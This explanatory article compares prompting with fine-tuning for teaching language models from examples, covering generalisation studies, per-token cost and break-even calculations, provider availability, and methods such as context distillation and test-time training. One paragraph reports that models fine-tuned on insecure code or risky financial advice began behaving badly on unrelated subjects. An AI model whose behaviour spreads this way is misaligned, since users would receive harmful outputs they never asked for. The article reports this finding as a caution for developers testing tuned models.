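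With 64 problems in each row, differences of a few points mean little. Reinforcement learning's lead on unrelated problems also disappeared when Zhang and colleagues trained on 256 problems instead of 64. The prompted model depended on the right example, which the researchers supplied. When a model instead chose the example from the 64 problem statements, it always found the right one for the first three rows. A search by text similarity did worse as a problem's wording diverged from the example's.

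### Where training generalises as well or better

Fine-tuning does better than in-context learning when no single example contains the answer and a model has to combine thousands of them. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on noisy distances between an unknown place, "City 50337", and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The place was Paris, but no training text said so. Afterwards the model could often say which country City 50337 was in or what people ate there, although it had never trained on such questions. In other tasks it learned how biased a coin was from single flips, and the definition of a function from pairs of inputs and outputs.

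Prompting did worse than fine-tuning on all five of Treutlein and colleagues' tasks and essentially failed on three. The comparison was unequal, since the prompts held at most 200 examples and training used about 5,000 per city. But scores hardly rose between 10 and 200 examples, so a somewhat longer prompt might not have helped that model. Prompting worked better with GPT-4. The researchers chose the tasks to show what training can do, made no effort to improve the prompts, and did not let the model reason before answering. Fine-tuning was also unreliable and failed to learn some of the functions.

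The model trained on functions could also run them backwards, but this probably isn't an exception to the reversal curse. If training leads the model to treat an invented name as standing for "add 14", it can already undo that by subtracting 14. The celebrities in Berglund and colleagues' study had no such familiar counterpart. Similarly, reversals partly succeeded in Lampinen and colleagues' hierarchy because related facts gave the model another way to reach the answer.

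Prompting usually has no advantage over fine-tuning when the model has to do the same task on new kinds of input. On artificial grammars, the two did equally well on altered languages, and in Mosbach and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning did as well as prompting or better on sentence pairs unlike the examples. Ghosh and colleagues reproduced fine-tuning's advantage on the same public dataset, but they report signs that the dataset was in the models' original training data.

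The reversal curse matters little to a bank that fine-tunes a model to sort messages, because the model will mostly do the same task it was trained on. It matters more to a company that trains a model on its manuals, because customers will ask about a fault by its symptoms, while the manual lists symptoms under the name of the fault. A capable model can answer such questions if the manuals fit in the prompt. Otherwise, the training data has to state the facts in both directions.

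Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour more widely than intended. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes experiments in which models trained on insecure code or risky financial advice began to behave badly on unrelated subjects. In another, a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act as if it lived in that century. These models learned a general way of behaving from narrow examples, whereas Berglund and colleagues' models could not recover a name from its description. Testing a fine-tuned model only on questions like its training examples would miss both problems.

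## Moving examples from the prompt into the weights

Developers usually move examples out of the prompt to save money. A prompt with 1,000 Banking-77 examples is about 27,400 tokens long, which adds up to 27.4 million tokens over 1,000 questions and 27.4 billion over a million. Caching lowers the price of those tokens without reducing their number.

### What the examples cost in the prompt

The table uses late-2026 list prices from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. It covers only the examples and leaves out the new message, the answer and the charge for writing the cache.

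| Model | Price per million tokens, new / cached | 1,000 questions, no cache | 1,000 questions, cached | 1,000,000 questions, no cache | 1,000,000 questions, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $0.20 | $219 | $5.48 | $219,200 | $5,480 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $0.40 | $219 | $10.96 | $219,200 | $10,960 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $0.15 | $82 | $4.11 | $82,200 | $4,110 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 / $0.03 | $8.22 | $0.82 | $8,220 | $822 |
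| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.01 | $2.74 | $0.27 | $2,740 | $274 |

Writing the examples to a cache once costs from a third of a cent for Haiku's five-minute copy to 55 cents for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12-hour copy. Anthropic warns that its newer models can need up to 35% more tokens for the same text, so the real costs for Claude may be higher than those in the table.

Providers now discount cached text more steeply than they did a few months ago. GPT-6 Astra charges a tenth of the normal price for it, GPT-6.2 Astra a twentieth and Fable 5.2 a fortieth. This weakens the case for retrieving examples for each question, which produces a new prompt every time. At Fable 5.2's prices, 150 freshly retrieved examples cost as much as 6,000 cached ones.

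Caching saves money only if questions arrive often enough. Anthropic keeps a copy for five minutes at 1.25 times the normal input price, or for an hour at twice the normal price. If a bank received 1,000 messages a month, one every 43 minutes, most five-minute copies would expire unused, and caching would cost more than sending the examples each time. Google charges for storage instead when a developer sets up a cache explicitly. For Flash-Lite, the rate is $1 per million tokens per hour, so keeping the 1,000 examples for a month costs about $20. Sending them uncached with each of the 1,000 messages would cost $8.22.

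### When a training run pays for itself

Google sells both prompting and fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which makes a direct comparison possible. It charges $3 per million training tokens and counts every token once per epoch. Thirty epochs on the 1,000 examples come to 822,000 tokens, or $2.47. In Google's global region, the tuned model costs the same per token as the original. The break-even point is the number of questions after which training is cheaper:

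```
N  =  (training cost + fixed cost of serving) / saving per question

training cost        =  E × k × t × p_train
saving per question  =  k × t × p_read  −  extra price of the tuned model
```

Here E is the number of epochs, k the number of examples, t the tokens per example, p_train the price of a training token and p_read the price of a token in the prompt. If serving has no fixed cost and the tuned model no extra price, k and t cancel:

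```
N  =  E × p_train / p_read

cached prompt, 30 epochs:     30 × 3 / 0.03  =  3,000 questions
uncached prompt, 30 epochs:   30 × 3 / 0.30  =    300 questions
cached prompt, 2 epochs:       2 × 3 / 0.03  =    200 questions
```

The break-even point is therefore the same for 100 examples as for 1,000, although the sums involved are ten times larger with 1,000. A search over 15 combinations of settings, like the one Bornschein and colleagues ran, would raise the training cost to $37 and the break-even point to 45,000 questions. Outside the global region, Google charges 1.5 times the normal price for the tuned Flash-Lite, but a bank message and its label are so short that the surcharge removes only about 1% of the saving.

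Fixed costs matter more, because a developer who trains an open model and rents a machine to serve it pays by the hour, whether or not questions arrive. At an assumed $2 an hour, the adapter is cheaper than a cached Flash-Lite prompt only if it handles more than about 2,400 questions an hour, day and night. Several adapters can share one copy of the base model, which spreads this cost over more tasks. Training is a small part of the bill. Google charges $0.67 per million tokens to tune Llama 3.1 8B, so the same 822,000 tokens cost 55 cents.

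All of this assumes that the tuned model answers as well as the prompted one, which may not be true on tasks with many categories. In Bertsch and colleagues' tests with 151 categories, fine-tuning never beat a prompt with the same number of examples.

### Which models developers can still fine-tune

Developers can't fine-tune most of the strongest models. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 it shut out organizations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will lose the ability to start training jobs on January 6, 2027. Eight days later, on January 14, OpenAI will shut down the last models on its fine-tuning price list, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their tuned versions.

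Google comes closest to offering its newest models for fine-tuning, with a list that includes Gemini 3.8 Flash but no Gemini 4 model. Google Cloud recommends starting with prompts and moving to fine-tuning with about 100 examples or more, somewhat above the 40 to 60 at which Bornschein and colleagues' curves crossed. It also lists lower costs as a benefit of tuning, since examples and long instructions can be removed from the prompt.

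Developers have fine-tuned Claude through Amazon's cloud. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced tuning for a model that is now several generations old, and described Bedrock as the only fully managed service that offered it. Developers have more options with open models. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (March 2026) announced support for gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5 72B and ten smaller models.

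A developer who wants to fine-tune on examples instead of putting them in the prompt therefore has to compare a tuned smaller or older model with a prompted newer one. The newer model may be more accurate even where the tuned one is cheaper.

### Copying the prompted model or learning from the labels

Methods for moving examples into the weights differ in what the model learns to match. Some train it to reproduce the answers it gives when the examples are in the prompt. These methods reduce the compute needed per query, but they stop improving with more examples where prompting does. Others train the model on the correct outputs, which can teach it things it failed to learn from the examples in the prompt. The table lists the methods covered in the rest of this section.

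| Method | What it starts from | What the model learns to match | Can it pass the prompt's plateau? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | examples and unlabelled questions | its own prompted answers | only slightly |
| Test-time training | the examples that come with a question | the examples' correct outputs | yes |
| Generated adapters | a description or a document | depends on how developers trained the generator | mostly no |
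| Self-generated training data | a document or a few examples | text the model wrote itself | sometimes |
| Training on prompts with examples | labelled examples | correct outputs | yes |
| Training on instructions | rules or program code | the instruction text | no, so far |

### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a model without the examples to imitate itself with them. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic described it in 2021, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, as a way to keep the effect of a long prompt of sample conversations without sending the prompt. For the bank, it would work like this:

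1. Collect unlabelled customer messages.
2. Run the model on each message with the 1,000 examples in the prompt, and record the probabilities it gives to the answers.
3. Train a copy on the messages alone, so that its probabilities move toward the recorded ones.
4. Use the copy without the examples.

The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match:

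```
loss  =  average over messages x of   sum over y of  p(y | C, x) × ln( p(y | C, x) / p′(y | x) )
```

Here p is the original model with the examples C, and p′ is the copy without them. Suppose that, for the message about the vanished top-up, the prompted model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "reverted top-up", 0.15 to "failed top-up" and 0.05 to everything else, while the copy starts at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The loss is 0.54, and training stops raising the copy's probability for "reverted top-up" once it also reaches 0.8. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct label would keep raising it toward 1.

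The copy therefore inherits the prompted model's mistakes, including any bias toward labels that are common in the prompt. It can still do better than a single prompt if the developer uses a different random set of examples for each message. The copy then learns the average of many prompts' predictions, which has a lower loss than the individual predictions do on average. For example, two prompts that give the right answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 have a mean loss of 0.65, but their average probability, 0.6, has a loss of 0.51. Averaging removes some of the effect of which examples were chosen and how they were ordered, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes with every prompt.

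Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, found that distilling examples beat training on them directly by 9% on Spider, a test of writing database queries. They also combined several distillations to use more examples than would fit in the context window. This helps most when the window is small, because a model that accepts a million tokens usually stops improving long before examples fill its window.

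The cost depends on how many messages the developer uses. Running 10,000 of them through Flash-Lite with cached examples costs $8.22, and training on the answers for three epochs costs another $2.47. The total of $10.69 would pay for about 13,000 ordinary questions with a cached prompt. The method needs no further human labels, but the collected messages have to resemble the ones that will arrive later.

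A related technique is distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Google Cloud offers this as a service through *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. If the larger model has the examples in its prompt, the smaller model can perform better than it would with the same prompt, but the larger model's accuracy is then the practical limit.

### Test-time training

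In test-time training, the model takes a few training steps on the examples just before answering, and the developer discards the weight changes afterward. Akyürek and colleagues (2024) applied it to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the model has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid.

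A puzzle with three input-output pairs provides very little training data, so the researchers generated more from it. They hid the output of one pair and used the other two as examples, then repeated this for each pair. The two examples can go in either order, and rotating or mirroring a grid gives eight orientations, so three pairs produce 3 × 2 × 8 = 48 training texts before any colors are swapped. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter on these texts, and the model then answered the real question with all the examples still in its prompt.

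With test-time training, a model with 8 billion weights solved 53.0% of ARC's public validation puzzles, and accuracy was up to six times that of fine-tuned models without the update. The researchers had first fine-tuned the model on similar puzzles, which they found essential, so the 53.0% does not measure what a brief update does for a model without that preparation. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 10 examples per task, test-time training raised accuracy from 50.5% with ordinary prompting to 57.8%.

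Those gains go beyond the plateau reached by adding examples to the prompt because the model trains on correct outputs. But each new set of examples needs its own training run, which delays the first answer. With a fixed set of examples, one could train once and keep the adapter, which amounts to the combined method that Bornschein and colleagues tested. Discarding the update makes sense only if each question comes with its own examples, as in ARC.

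Tandon and colleagues used the same idea to save computation in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025). Their model reads a long text in pieces and, after each piece, updates some of its weights by training on next-token prediction. Its attention covers only recent text. During the original training, they adjusted the starting weights so that these updates would help. In models with 3 billion weights, accuracy improved with longer texts about as much as it did with full attention, and at 128,000 tokens the model was 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention. The updates replaced attention to distant text and did not raise accuracy above what full attention reached.

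### Networks that write adapters

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) uses one to produce an adapter from a written description of a task. The hypernetwork receives a vector representing the description and an input identifying the target layer, and returns the matrices A and B for that layer. Training the hypernetwork takes a lot of compute, but producing a new adapter then takes a single run of this small network and no training steps.

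The researchers trained one version to reproduce nine existing adapters, and the adapters it produced matched the originals on their tasks. When they trained it on hundreds of tasks, it also produced useful adapters for tasks it hadn't been trained on.

A task description can contain only a small part of the information in 1,000 examples. A hypernetwork given "Sort these messages into 77 categories" can identify the kind of task, which helps a model recognise a familiar skill, but it can't infer that a message about a found card belongs under "link to existing card". Adapters generated from descriptions therefore act more like a good instruction than a large set of examples.

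*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), from some of the same researchers, trains a hypernetwork to approximate context distillation of a whole document in one step, so that the adapted model answers as if the document were in its prompt. In a recall test, the adapted model found hidden facts almost perfectly in texts more than four times as long as its context window. Storage should not prevent this from working for examples, since a small adapter can easily hold the labels of 1,000 bank messages. But the hypernetwork is still trained to reproduce how the model behaves with the text in its prompt, so the method lets the model use long prompts with less compute, even beyond its context window, without improving how it learns from them.

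### Models that write their own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose its own training material in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, a method they call SEAL. It has an inner loop, which changes the weights, and an outer loop, which improves the choices:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of statements that follow from the passage.
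2. A copy of the model trains on the self-edit.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The share of correct answers is the reward, and reinforcement learning makes self-edits that earned a high reward more likely.

Qwen2.5 7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly with no training on the passage and 33.5% after training on the passage itself. Training on statements that the model wrote before the outer loop raised accuracy to 39.7%. Training on statements it wrote after the outer loop raised accuracy to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% from statements written by the much larger GPT-4.1. Rewriting the text, as in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments with added inferences, accounted for 6.2 points of the gain over training on the passage itself, and the reward accounted for another 7.3.

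Each answer is a phrase from the passage, so the questions are easy for a model that has the passage in its prompt. Using self-edits instead saves tokens but considerably lowers accuracy on facts, so these figures are not an argument against keeping the passage in the prompt.

The result was different on ARC puzzles, where a self-edit chose how to create more examples from the given ones and which training settings to use. On a small set of puzzles that the researchers had selected as suitable, success rose from 20% with self-edits written before reinforcement learning to 72.5% with those written after it. The improvement again came from training on correct outputs. SEAL trains a copy of the model for each self-edit it evaluates, which makes the outer loop slow. Accuracy on earlier passages also fell as the model learned more of them.

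### Training on retrieved examples

Developers can also keep a few examples in the prompt and train the model to use them well. Bornschein and colleagues' combined method did this with random examples. The model could then use new examples, such as corrections from customers, without another training run. *Contrast Matters* finds that whether this works depends on how similar the training examples are to the question.

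The experiments covered translation from English, in 32 combinations of model, language and test set, plus the database and command tasks. Each prompt contained zero to five examples during training and five at test time. The researchers grouped test questions by their similarity to the closest example in the prompt.

| Examples in the training prompts | No close match at test time | Very close match at test time |
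|---|---|---|
| None | good | worse than the untuned model |
| Random | good | worse than training with none |
| Most similar to the question | weakest of the tuned models in translation | good |
| Mixed | competitive | among the best |

Ordinary fine-tuning weakened the model's existing ability to use examples in the prompt. The untuned model gained more from a closely related example than the tuned one did. Training with random examples in the prompt weakened this ability further, presumably because such examples rarely help and the model learns to ignore them.

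Models trained with similar examples learned less of the task in their weights. The researchers tested for blind copying by including a paraphrase of the question among the examples and swapping the examples' answers. A model that matches inputs would give the paraphrase's new answer, while one that copies blindly might give any of the others. The models trained on similar examples copied blindly more often. The researchers call this a stress test because real prompts do not have scrambled answers.

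Their remedy is to mix different kinds of prompt, with random examples in a share 1 − p of them. Half of the remaining prompts contain the examples most similar to the question. The other half contain one similar example among random ones, so the model has to work out which example matters. In a further small share of prompts, the researchers replace one example with a paraphrase of the question, paired with the correct answer. Values of p between 0.1 and 0.5 worked about equally well.

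The paraphrases may also make the result look better than it is. In one of the four test conditions, the prompt contains a paraphrase of the question with the right answer, so a model can answer correctly by copying, and only the mixed method was trained on such prompts. When it was trained without them, its accuracy on very close matches fell. Near-identical earlier cases do occur when customers correct a translation, but they are less common in most tasks.

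The experiments did not include classification, so it is unclear how far the pattern holds for the bank's messages. They also used no more than five examples. In a long prompt, random examples would include some close matches anyway, which could make the choice of examples less important.

### Instructions in place of examples

The bank probably has written rules for its categories, such as that a customer who has found a lost card belongs under "link to existing card". Training on a rule like this could replace many examples if it changed the model's behavior, but training on a text normally teaches a model to reproduce it. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to make the model follow the instructions too.

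They generated short Python functions with invented names, built from arithmetic, loops and conditions. For 100 functions the model saw both the code and 30 examples of the function at work. For another 100 it saw only the code, and the test was to compute their results. Training used two losses:

```
instruction loss  =  − ln p(code | task name)
execution loss    =  − ln p(result | task name, input)
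```

In the more successful order, the model first trained with both losses on the 100 functions that came with examples, which taught it how code relates to behaviour. It then trained on the code of the other 100 with the instruction loss alone. At test time the prompt included a function's name and an input, but not the code.

After both stages, Qwen3 14B computed 37% of the results correctly. With only one stage, accuracy was low or close to zero. The untrained model scored zero because it had no way to know which function an invented name referred to. Cook and colleagues also used 20 templates to vary the wording that introduced each function, and found that the method needed this variation. Code worked better than a description of the same function in ordinary English, though the gap was smaller in larger models.

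One definition worked as well as training on up to 100 examples of the same function. But the first stage used 100 × 30 = 3,000 examples, so at 100 examples per function, definitions save examples overall only after about 30 new functions. The model that learned from examples had also been through the first stage, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how many examples a model without that stage would need.

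Putting the code in the prompt still gave more reliable results than training on it. Training removes the instruction from the prompt but lowers accuracy.

Instructions helped more when the examples were unbalanced. Cook and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. Most of the examples used a few popular shifts, as text on the web does, and the model did worse on other shifts. Training on code for the cipher avoided most of this problem, and training on both code and examples worked best, because the code covers every shift and the examples show how to carry it out. Bank messages also include many examples of common problems and few of rare ones. A rule could cover the rare categories, but the study tested exact procedures, while the bank's rules are written in prose and leave room for judgment, so the result may not apply there.
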